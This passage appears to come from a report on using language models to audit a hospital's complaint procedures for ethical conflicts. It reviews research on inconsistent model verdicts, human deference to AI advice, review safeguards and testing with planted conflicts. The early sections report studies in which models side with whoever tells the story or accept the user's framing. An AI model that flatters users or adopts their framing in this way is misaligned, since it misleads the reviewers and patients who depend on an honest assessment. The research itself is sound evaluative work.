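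The 78% is seven pairs out of nine, all about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia. The models were also small (the largest had 20 billion parameters), and the versions differed in more than wording. One stressed the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In a scenario about library funding, one version added that rural readers had no alternative, and another that the busy branches would be overwhelmed, so a sensible person might answer them differently. The method can also be too strict. In the worked example, both answers about the mother call the question complex and weigh honesty against harm, yet the method counts them as a conflict because the logical statements do not quite match.

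The scenario closest to an audit involved a company policy of dismissing employees after repeated violations, applied to a remorseful employee in difficult circumstances. The models contradicted themselves in three of nine pairs when the prompts stressed outcomes, and in none when the prompts stressed duty. We can conclude little about policies in general from so few pairs.

A model's reasons can also contradict its verdict, as they did in 13% of the sampled answers that people read for Elkins and Chun. Madur asked his models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict. Between quick answers and answers after longer reasoning, the theory changed in 9% to 19% of the scenarios, but the verdict changed in only 1% to 9%. A model can evidently give R4 the same grade and justify it differently each time.

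### Steadier but no better

Repeatable grades can still be wrong, and training a model to be more consistent may not make them any better.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a small Google model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and then compared them in pairs, in both orders. Training reinforced the answers that won. The researchers then tested the model on new material:

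| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer caveats. It was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options swapped places, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at interpreting fables. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. If the hospital introduced R4 as "the rule that gets patients a quick answer", such a model might firmly and repeatedly grade it as minor.

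Putting four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, further reduced how often the model changed its verdict, to 2.1%. It also made the model less likely to side with the storyteller, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. These results come from one small model, with each version trained only once, and larger models may respond differently. They are still a good reason to test consistency and accuracy separately.

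### When inconsistency is useful

Human ethics committees are inconsistent too, so a hospital that rejects a model for changing its grades may end up with reviewers who do the same. Some inconsistency is also informative. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the posts on which a model's repeated verdicts varied most were about twice as likely to get a different verdict after a rewrite. Second thoughts in the models' written reasoning were also a warning sign. When they appeared in all three formats, the verdicts matched across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when there were none.

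A single answer does not show this uncertainty. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested models on *CLASH*, a benchmark of 345 high-stakes dilemmas that is unrelated to the system of the same name for finding contradictory rules. When the right answer was that the decision could go either way, GPT-5 was correct only 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. If R4 is such a case, a hospital that asks once will probably get a firm grade, and it may need to ask several times to discover that the model could easily have given a different one.

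This defence does not cover the largest shifts that Libert and colleagues found. Somebody who is torn over the chemical leak should be torn however the question is worded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one side almost every time with one wording and the other side almost every time with another, so ten runs of either prompt would have looked unanimous. The hospital therefore has to vary the wording to find out whether R4 is a hard case, and even then it learns nothing about the rule from which wording changes the grade.

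### From personal dilemmas to policies

The results on flattery and self-justification may not apply when a model grades R4 alone. Unlike a Reddit post, whose narrator wants to be in the right, R4 is one impersonal sentence that gives the model no one to side with. But a policy is written from the institution's side, and to judge how serious R4 is, the model needs a case such as the patient's fall, which someone has to write from a chosen viewpoint.

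Models' grades for close calls are probably unstable in audits too. In the Reddit study, models changed 54.0% of their verdicts that no one was at fault and 50.6% of those that everyone was, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. R4 is closer to the first two kinds of case, because the manager does nothing wrong by following it and the hospital gains speed in return. The models' explanations were also more confident when the story was in the third person. Most policies are written in the third person too, so a confident tone in an audit report doesn't show that the grade is stable.

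The workplace scenarios are a closer match because they include instructions from an employer and a legal review, but the models had to act under a rule rather than assess it. Elkins and Chun caution that their results concern opinions about dilemmas and may not extend to instructions in policy documents. They also found that models were about half as sensitive to framing in medical dilemmas as in financial ones, though they tested only two dilemmas in each field. A hospital can use all these studies to decide what to test, but not to estimate an error rate.

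### Grading R4 from both sides

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design for such a test. It contains 60 disputes, each with one set of facts and an account from each party. Four versions of every dispute vary which party is "me" and whose account comes first. The hospital can write two accounts of the patient's fall in the same way:

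- **The manager:** "A patient fell on my ward on Sunday night, when two nurses were on duty instead of three. I drew up the rota, and I know everyone who was there. Under R4, I investigate her complaint. I can finish by Thursday, while an outsider would need two weeks."
- **The patient:** "I fell on Sunday night, when two nurses were on duty instead of three. Under R4, the ward manager investigates my complaint. She drew up the rota, and she knows everyone who was there. She can finish by Thursday, while an outsider would need two weeks."

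Both accounts contain the same facts. The hospital can do the same for R3, with one account from the clerk and one from the bus driver. Suppose that it runs each account ten times and gets these invented results:

| Account | Minor | Moderate | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3, clerk | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| R3, bus driver | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| R4, manager | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| R4, patient | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The grade for R3 is stable. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious), the grades for R4 average 2.1, which is close to moderate, but only 6 of the 20 runs graded it moderate. The report should therefore show both sets of grades, with the reasons for each.

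The prompt itself has to stay the same for every rule. Otherwise R3 might look worse than R4 only because somebody asked about it differently. It could read:

> Quote the words of the rule that cause the conflict. State who is worse off, how, and what the hospital gains. Then grade the conflict as minor if it causes inconvenience, moderate if people lose significant time or money, and serious if some people cannot complain or cannot get a fair investigation. If the grade depends on a fact that is not in the text, answer "cannot tell" and name the fact.

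The prompt does not mention what the hospital thinks of the rule, and anyone who disagrees with a grade should raise it with a person rather than argue with the model. For rules near the top of the list, the hospital can also ask the model whether to adopt R4 or a version with an outside investigator, then ask again with the options in reverse order. If the answer changes, the hospital should not count it in favor of either version.

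Three runs are too few. If a model is equally likely to call R4 serious or not, the chance that all its runs agree is:

chance of agreement = 2 × 0.5ⁿ

If a model chose between two ratings at random, three runs would all agree with probability 0.25, and that agreement would look like a firm judgment. The probability falls to about 0.06 with five runs and about 0.002 with ten. Since wording can affect the ratings far more than chance does, it is better to run five wordings of each account twice than one wording ten times. The hospital should also keep the results of every run, so that nobody can pick out the mildest.

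The model gives its reason before the grade because it writes its reply from beginning to end, so a reason written after the grade cannot have influenced it. A reason written first may still not have influenced the grade. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard their models' explanations as justifications that changed along with the verdicts, not as a reliable record of how the models reached them. But the reason lets a reviewer check whether R4 contains the quoted words and whether the burden would really fall on the patient, neither of which can be checked from the word "serious" alone. If the quotation is wrong or the reason does not support the grade, the hospital should discard the grade, no matter how many runs agree on it.

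## Human review of the findings and deference by non-expert reviewers

A quotation and a reason help only if somebody checks them. The checker will probably be the complaints officer, who knows how the hospital runs but has no training in ethics. She has the four rules, the audit standard and the model's findings, and must decide which findings go to the board.

The reviewer can make two kinds of error. Suppose the model wrongly flags R1 as conflicting with fairness because harmed patients hear from staff within 10 days and other patients do not. The hospital defined fairness as equal effort in complaining and an investigator with no personal stake, and R1 affects neither. If she accepts the finding, she makes what researchers call an error of commission, and the board may weaken a good rule. If the model leaves out R3 and she doesn't notice, she makes an error of omission.

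The complaints officer can catch the false alarm by comparing the finding with R1 and the definition of fairness, but nothing in the list of findings points to R3. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes the same problem in legal documents drafted with AI. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but a draft gives no sign of a precedent it has left out, so the lawyer has to redo the work to find the gap. The complaints officer would likewise have to read the procedure herself to find R3.

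### How people check an AI's work

An experiment on software comes close to her task. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and had 29 professional developers review them. The developers reviewed one program unaided and another with a list of problems written by ChatGPT, which they could cut, reword or add to. For a third, they had a list of every planted flaw, which the researchers falsely presented as ChatGPT's work.

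The developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised. Many of those problems may have been real, so the figure alone doesn't prove deference, which means accepting a finding because the model reported it rather than because one has weighed the reasons. Stronger evidence is that the developers commented on widely varying parts of the programs when unaided, but mostly stayed with the places a list mentioned when they had one. ChatGPT's list led them to report more minor flaws but no more serious ones. It saved no time, and neither did the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

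*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports something similar from 71 people who looked for faults in AI systems, with and without AI assistance. The AI's suggestions gave them new ideas for attacks but could also narrow what they tried next. A list of findings that omits R3 could likewise draw the complaints officer's attention away from R3.

Expert reviewers can also miss an AI's errors or be misled by them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. In a 2020 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

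Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are probably easier to settle, because reviewers can compare the note with the conversation. Even so, omissions may be harder to spot than mistakes.

The effort of disagreeing also affects deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the complaints officer can accept a finding with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages deference.

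Nobody in these experiments checked claims about an institution's values, so the experiments cannot show how much better an ethicist would do at this than a complaints officer.

### Experiments on moral advice

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that deference is harder to detect when there is no agreed answer. Whether R4 gives up too much fairness for speed is one such question. Experiments on moral advice avoid this problem by giving people advice in one direction or the other and measuring how far their answers move. The evidence in this part covers only personal dilemmas and invented emergencies, not institutional rules.

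Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three such studies in the United Kingdom. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, somebody has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, favoring either the selfish or the considerate option. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", a man with a PhD in philosophy.

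Participants answered on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (considerate). Selfish advice lowered their answers by about 13 points compared with considerate advice, and this effect did not differ significantly between the philosopher and ChatGPT. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT) and, when the advice was considerate, as more trustworthy. With only 189 participants, the study could have missed a difference of several points in how persuasive the two advisers were.

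The second study tested whether a chatbot's bad track record makes people more careful about its advice. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions of their own, then saw its advice on the dilemma and answered again. Some participants used a version that the researchers had made useless, which advised one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale, but it was just as persuasive. Selfish and considerate advice moved answers 24 points apart among people who had used the good chatbot and 29 points apart among those who had used the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the complaints officer that the model makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to keep her from accepting the next one.

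In the third study, all 663 participants received selfish advice, but the reasons given for it varied. Some participants saw good reasons, some saw only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. Advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the selfish option, but the researchers had not registered this effect as a prediction and advise caution about it.

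Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough. If so, reviewers would catch absurd findings but could easily accept a false alarm that sounds reasonable, like the one about R1.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reached the same result about reasons in a larger, preregistered experiment with 1,269 people in the United States. Their paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The table gives the share who thought it was right.

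| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source of the advice made a significant difference. Because every participant received advice, the figures measure the gap between people given opposite advice, but not how far the advice moved them from what they would have thought on their own. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever gives it. A tired committee reviewing R4 might welcome advice for that reason.

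Distrust of AI seems to offer little protection against deferring to it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies with over 2,600 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones even when the advice was the same. But in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted AI less and still moved towards its advice. In a four-study dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were.

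Self-doubt may matter more than whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people judge two trolley dilemmas and then showed them ChatGPT's case for the opposite view. About a third switched sides on each dilemma. People who had been less confident, or had found the question harder, were easier to sway, while trust in AI made no difference. But labels did have an effect in *Me vs. the machine?*, which was not about moral advice. People were less inclined to recommend following the same advice when they thought it came from ChatGPT.

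### Good advice and wrong reasons

People are also less reluctant to take moral advice from an AI once they see the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In a pilot study, people compared the columnist's advice with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

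The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to ask an AI in 27.4% of cases. The second saw both pieces of advice with their sources and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third saw the advice without its sources and found the AI's more useful in 53.7%. The first figure is hard to compare with the other two because that group was asked whose advice they would like, not which advice was more useful. The last two groups are easier to compare, and the gap between them suggests that the AI label made people choose the AI's advice about seven percentage points less often. Telling the complaints officer that a model wrote the findings might make her slightly stricter with all of them, but it wouldn't help her tell the false alarms from the real conflicts.

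The experiments date from 2023 and 2025, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Today's models may write more persuasively than GPT-4 did.

A finding can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the model reports that R4 conflicts with fairness because ward managers have no legal training, when the actual reason is that they investigate their own wards. The complaints officer accepts the finding because R4 does conflict with fairness. The hospital then sends its ward managers on a course, which doesn't resolve the conflict.

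Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested how much people care about the difference. They measured the values of 121 people and gave each of them three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. One recommended the option the person's values favoured, but for reasons the person cared less about. Another appealed to the person's main values but recommended the opposite option. The third appealed to the person's main values and recommended the favoured option. Participants most often said they would consult the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices).

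This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people pay attention to reasons when they choose an adviser. It doesn't contradict Landes and colleagues, who measured whether reasons change people's answers. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew. For new tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time if the AI would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on the person's behalf. The study inferred what people would decide from a questionnaire about their values, so some participants may have disagreed with the "right" decision.

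### When a non-expert should defer

The low score of the human reviewers in *LegalWiz* suggests that the complaints officer might do worse without the model. *PRISM* (2026) compares AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. The AI reviewer with the best recall found 64% of the critical flaws, against 31% for human reviews. Only about 3.6% of the flaws it raised were clearly invalid, though the true share of invalid flaws may be higher. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), models flagged relevant studies that researchers had wrongly excluded from literature reviews. The paper recommends using models as a second check, particularly for novices.

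Human review can even make an accurate list of findings worse. GPT-5.1 reported 81 contradictions in the local government's policies, of which 76 were real and five were false alarms. A reviewer who judged each finding correctly 80% of the time would remove about four of the false alarms but also about 15 of the real contradictions, so it would be better to accept the whole list.

The opposite is true of a poor list, such as the one from the privacy policies, which had 18 real contradictions and 102 false alarms. The same reviewer would remove about 82 of the false alarms and three or four of the real contradictions. How much the complaints officer should defer therefore depends on the model's precision with documents like the hospital's.

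The case for deference is good for R1 and R2, since whether they contradict each other has a definite answer. It is much weaker for R4, because no expert can say how much delay fairness is worth. Landes and colleagues explain that philosophers also object to moral deference because it leaves people without an understanding of their own. At the hospital, an officer who accepted the finding about R4 on trust couldn't explain it to an angry ward manager or recognise the same fault in the next procedure.

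### Ways to make the review better

Several changes to the review could reduce deference, but most of them do nothing about conflicts that the model missed.

| Change | False alarms | Missed conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the procedure before the findings | Some help | Main benefit |
| Hide the model's severity grades | May help | No help |
| Demand a quoted clause | Exposes invented or misread rules | No help |
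| Insert known false findings | Shows whether reviewers accept them | No help |
| Add an affected person or an ethicist | May help | May help, if they also read the procedure |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its answer. But all the participants in Landes's second and third studies, and all of Tamura's, answered before they saw any advice, and many still changed their minds. The greater benefit of having the complaints officer read the procedure before seeing the model's findings is that the officer may find conflicts the model missed.

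Suppose the hospital's procedures contain 100 conflicts and the model misses 24, as GPT-5.1 did with the planted contradictions. An officer who reads only the findings leaves all 24 missed, and loses more if she rejects any real ones. If she first reads the procedures on her own and catches half of the conflicts, the number still missed is:

24 × (1 − 0.5) = 12

This assumes that she is as likely to catch a conflict the model missed as any other. That is probably optimistic, because she and the model both have trouble connecting rules in different documents. If she caught only a quarter of the model's 24 misses, 18 would remain. At worst, she would find only conflicts already on the model's list, and all 24 would remain. With rules like R3, she might catch more than half of the misses, since she has met the people who cannot get to the desk.

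She may also become less independent over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people who work with a machine gradually adopt its assumptions. After a year of reading the model's findings, she may look for the same things it flags. She should sometimes audit procedures without it.

Looking for omissions takes time. *One note in three* (2026), a check of notes written by AI for doctors, searched specifically for omissions and found 1,284 candidates, of which only 78 were confirmed. The complaints officer cannot check all the hospital's policies this way, but she could check a random sample and the policies that have drawn the most complaints.

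She should write down her own findings before she opens the model's, and they should stay on the list even if the model reported nothing similar. This record also lets the hospital measure deference to the model. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a standard method: counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after receiving wrong advice.

The complaints officer can grade the findings herself, in random order and with the model's severity grades hidden, and then compare her grades with the model's. A "serious" label from a model is weak evidence that a finding is real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models that reviewed other models' work labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms, although some of those may have been real defects. This doesn't prove that people review better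 without the label, but hiding it takes little effort.

**Demanding a quoted clause.** *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. But research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, R1 and R2 may be in different policies, but anyone can see the problem once the model quotes them side by side. A quotation from R4, however, proves only that the rule exists. The officer should therefore record separately whether she accepts the finding and whether she accepts the reason for it. Doing so would have exposed the mistake about legal training.

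*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends written reasons for agreeing, not just for disagreeing, and a later check on a sample of the agreements. This would at least make agreeing as much work as disagreeing, but the written reasons may still be rationalisations. Among Krügel's participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, though the wording was identical.

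**Inserting known false findings.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which experts stopped watching a reliable machine closely and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. It therefore recommends exposing reviewers to deliberate errors. The hospital could add a few false findings to each list, tell the officer it has done so, and remove them before the list reaches the board. The false findings have to be plausible, like the claim about R1 and fairness, because an absurd one wouldn't test her judgment. The hospital also has to count the real conflicts she rejects, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

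**Adding an affected person or an ethicist.** This option has the least direct evidence. An ethicist could explain why R4 is a problem even if every ward manager is honest. But the ethicists and clergy in Meincke's pilot rated GPT-4's advice about as highly as the columnist's, and the physicians missed most of the planted errors, so professional credentials don't remove the need to read the procedure. An affected person, such as the bus driver from the earlier test case, can contribute firsthand knowledge, in her case that she cannot be at the desk before 4.

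She may also be the least confident person in the room, and Tamura's results suggest that unsure people are the easiest to sway. Everyone on the panel should therefore write down their judgement before the discussion starts. No ward manager should review the finding about R4, for the same reason that none should investigate their own ward. The hospital should keep the written judgements, because whoever signs the audit will have to answer for the findings the panel rejected as well as those it accepted.

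## Testing the audit against planted conflicts and expert reviewers

Before anyone signs an audit, the hospital needs a rough idea of how many conflicts the model misses and how many of its findings are wrong. Error rates from audits of police manuals and university regulations are only a guide, because the hospital has different documents, a different prompt and its own audit standard. The hospital can test the audit on its own material in four ways.

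| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conflicts | The share of known conflicts that the model finds | Whether real conflicts are equally easy to find |
| Comparison with experts | Whether the model's findings match those of qualified people | Who is right when they differ |
| Overlap between two independent lists | Roughly how many conflicts are on neither list | Conflicts that nobody would think of |
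| Complaints, appeals and incidents | Whether a rule that passed the audit later harmed someone | Harm to people who never complain |

### Writing planted conflicts

A tester plants a conflict by changing or adding a rule in a copy of a real policy. She also writes an answer key listing the words that cause the conflict, the value they undermine and the people they leave worse off.

To plant a contradiction like the one between R1 and R2, the tester needs two rules. One could require staff to enclose the incident record with the hospital's first letter to the patient. The other, in the records policy, could forbid any incident record from leaving the building until the safety board has met. The rules conflict only when the letter is due before the meeting. A colleague should check that no third rule resolves the conflict.

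A tester can write a conflict like R3 more easily by starting with a person and working back to the rule. A deaf patient may be unable to use the telephone, so the tester adds "Patients must confirm their complaint by telephone within two days." The rule shouldn't mention deafness or equal access, because the model could then match those words to the definition of fairness without inferring how the rule affects a deaf patient.

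A conflict like R4 has to include a benefit as well as a loss. If one letter answers every complaint about the same ward, staff save time and fewer complaints wait in a queue, but patients learn less about their own care. The answer key should list both the gain in speed and the loss of openness, and a model that reports only the loss has found half of the conflict. The key should not include a judgment on whether the trade-off is acceptable.

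Each planted conflict also needs a harmless version, because otherwise a model that objected to every rule would get a perfect score. The harmless version of the telephone rule lets patients confirm by telephone, email or letter, with no deadline. A model that flags both versions is probably reacting to the word "telephone".

### Why most tests use invented conflicts

Most published tests use invented conflicts because real documents don't come with a list of the conflicts they contain. Confidentiality is another reason. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, consider it inappropriate to put confidential research plans through cloud-based models such as ChatGPT. Invented cases also can't have been in the model's training data, whereas published ones may have been.

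Grohmann (2025) considered both confidentiality and training data in *EthicAlly*, which describes a prototype that comments on the ethics of social science research proposals. The prototype runs on Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote the first version of the prompt, and returns a report with a risk score from 1 to 5. For the first test, Grohmann had ChatGPT-4o write 25 proposals, each built around a particular ethical problem. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24 of them. It missed the problem in a plan to offer homeless people incentives to take up work. Grohmann saw the plan as an attempt to make them conform to social norms, but concedes that many human reviewers would also have thought it harmless.

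One of the 25 resembles R4. Grohmann asked for a study in which a doctor interviews patients on his own ward, with the problem left implicit, but the proposal states in one sentence that the principal investigator is also the ward's lead consultant. EthicAlly's prompt listed conflict of interest among the principles to check, so the model only had to connect the stated fact with the listed principle. With R4, the model has to infer that a ward manager may have drawn up the rota that led to the harm.

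Grohmann acknowledges that having one AI test another may leave out the errors and complications of real proposals. The two models may also share blind spots. If language models tend to overlook patients who are afraid of the ward manager, ChatGPT won't plant that conflict, and the test won't show whether Claude would miss it. The gap between invented and real errors can be large, as it was in the financial documents that Lovering and colleagues studied.

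Some of Grohmann's proposals were disguised versions of real ones, and the hospital can do the same with old complaints. Staff and former patients should write most of the planted conflicts. If a model also writes some, the hospital should score those separately and ignore them if they turn out to be much easier.

### How much a recall of 76% proves

Suppose the hospital plants 50 conflicts and the model finds 38, for a recall of 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76. A different 50 would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval gives a range for the true recall, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

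interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of planted conflicts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With the hospital's numbers:

interval = (0.798 ± 0.124) ÷ 1.077 = 0.63 to 0.86

The model could therefore be missing from one conflict in seven to more than one in three. With 200 planted conflicts and the same recall, the interval would narrow to between 70% and 81%. Running the same 50 conflicts four times would not narrow it this way, because the repeats show how much the model varies but add no new conflicts. By the same formula, EthicAlly's 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between 80% and 99%.

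The overall figure can also hide a weakness. The 38 might break down like this:

| Kind of conflict | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, like R1 and R2 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Value conflicts with no gain, like R3 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| Trade-offs, like R4 | 15 | 7 | 47% | 25% to 70% |

A hospital that saw only the 76% figure might rely on the model to find trade-offs, even though it misses about half of them. The intervals also account only for chance. They apply to real conflicts only if the planted ones are a fair sample of them, and no formula can correct for planted conflicts that are too easy to find.

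### Extracting facts and judging ethics

Comparing the model with experts on real documents avoids that problem. The closest existing practice is ethics committees' review of research proposals, in which they decide whether a study treats its participants properly. Several studies have tested models on parts of this work, though some tested only reading.

Fukataki and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms, ten times for each item. GPT-4o described a study's aims and background fully accurately in 80% of runs, and GPT-4 did so in 30%. The remaining runs were partly accurate. Both models scored 100% on the study design and on the risks and benefits to participants. One person did all the scoring, and the study did not compare the results with a committee's review. The researchers say they did not test whether the models could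 make ethical judgments but plan to do so later.

Their comparison of prompts is useful for an audit. A prompt that specified where to look and how to answer produced the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. A standard prompt produced between three and eight, including the protection of personal information, which is a safeguard rather than a benefit. The models also had trouble with complicated PDFs and scanned text, and converting the files to Word with uniform headings made the output more stable. The hospital should convert its policies this way before the audit, or it may blame the model for missing a rule that the model never received in readable form.

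*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* also tests models on a task close to a checklist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot each checked the information sheets from six clinical trials against British standards, using 32 set queries. Two reviewers who did not know which model wrote each answer rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% of ChatGPT's and 45.2% of Copilot's. A model that does well on such a test could be relied on to report that R3 limits complaints to weekdays between 9 and 4, but the test does not show whether it would notice the bus driver's problem.

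In *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 about the ethics of invented studies, each described in no more than 100 words, and two experts discussed the answers. The answers covered informed consent for people with dementia and the risks of a lumbar puncture, but contained little on psychological care or wider ethical issues.

The model's answers were also generic. It gave almost the same list for a dementia study with blood samples and memory tests as for a depression study with brain scans and a long questionnaire. Both lists warned against deception, although neither study description mentioned any. For the dementia study, the model added advice about placebos in case the study used them. A long enough standard list will contain most of the items on any answer key, so the hospital should count a planted conflict as found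 only if the model quotes the right rule and explains who is worse off.

### Publication ethics cases

*Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) compared language models' advice with a real panel's. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) runs a forum where journal editors present anonymised cases and other members advise them. In late 2025 the researchers gave 12 authorship cases, all from 2020, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used three prompts of varying detail and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

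| Criterion | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Practical recommendations | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Clarity and structure | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Safety and no invented facts | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Consistency with COPE's principles | 4.12 | 4.45 |
| Overall appropriateness | 4.03 | 3.82 |
| Agreement with the forum's view | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Identifying the ethical issues | 3.91 | 3.82 |

Gemini's and DeepSeek's answers each had major disagreements with the forum in 8% of cases, and DeepSeek's had minor disagreements in another 8%. None of the differences between the two models was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cases.

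Both models got full marks for practical advice but did worst, or nearly so, at recognising what the problem was. In one case, two medical societies had written a guideline together and wanted to publish it in both their journals, with the authors in a different order in each. The forum suggested naming the group as the author. Both models missed this option and favoured publishing in a single journal. In another case, an author wanted to retract a paper to add omitted colleagues. Both models missed the forum's point that authorship alone is no reason for a retraction. *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) likewise warns that a high-scoring answer can depart from the reasoning that a policy task requires. An audit could also score well for a clear, practical plan to extend R3's opening hours by an hour, even though the plan would not help a patient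 who cannot travel.

The prompt made some difference. Gemini's score for identifying the issues was 3.55 with the shortest prompt and 4.09 with the more detailed ones. With the shortest prompt, Gemini also suggested that a journal might, in rare cases, publish an urgent public-health paper whose authors the journal couldn't reach.

The models also made suggestions that nobody on the forum had made, such as training editors to calm angry authors. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan think many of these add value, but they think one of them, a temporary notice on a paper whose authorship was in dispute, is risky. In the hospital's test, somebody will have to judge whether each finding that the experts did not make is a false alarm or something they overlooked.

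The two researchers agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.76), but they had designed the scoring system together. The cases had also been public for years, so the models may have seen the forum's answers in training.

### Two ethicists and ten model reports

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, compares independent reviews of a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which young girls promote beauty products. Two ethicists each reviewed the proposal, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times with nearly the same instructions.

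One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they shared only three: privacy, bias in the data and the vulnerability of children. All ten model reports included those three. Together, the reports covered ten of the ethicists' 12 distinct issues and added data security, conflicts of interest and the plan for sharing the results.

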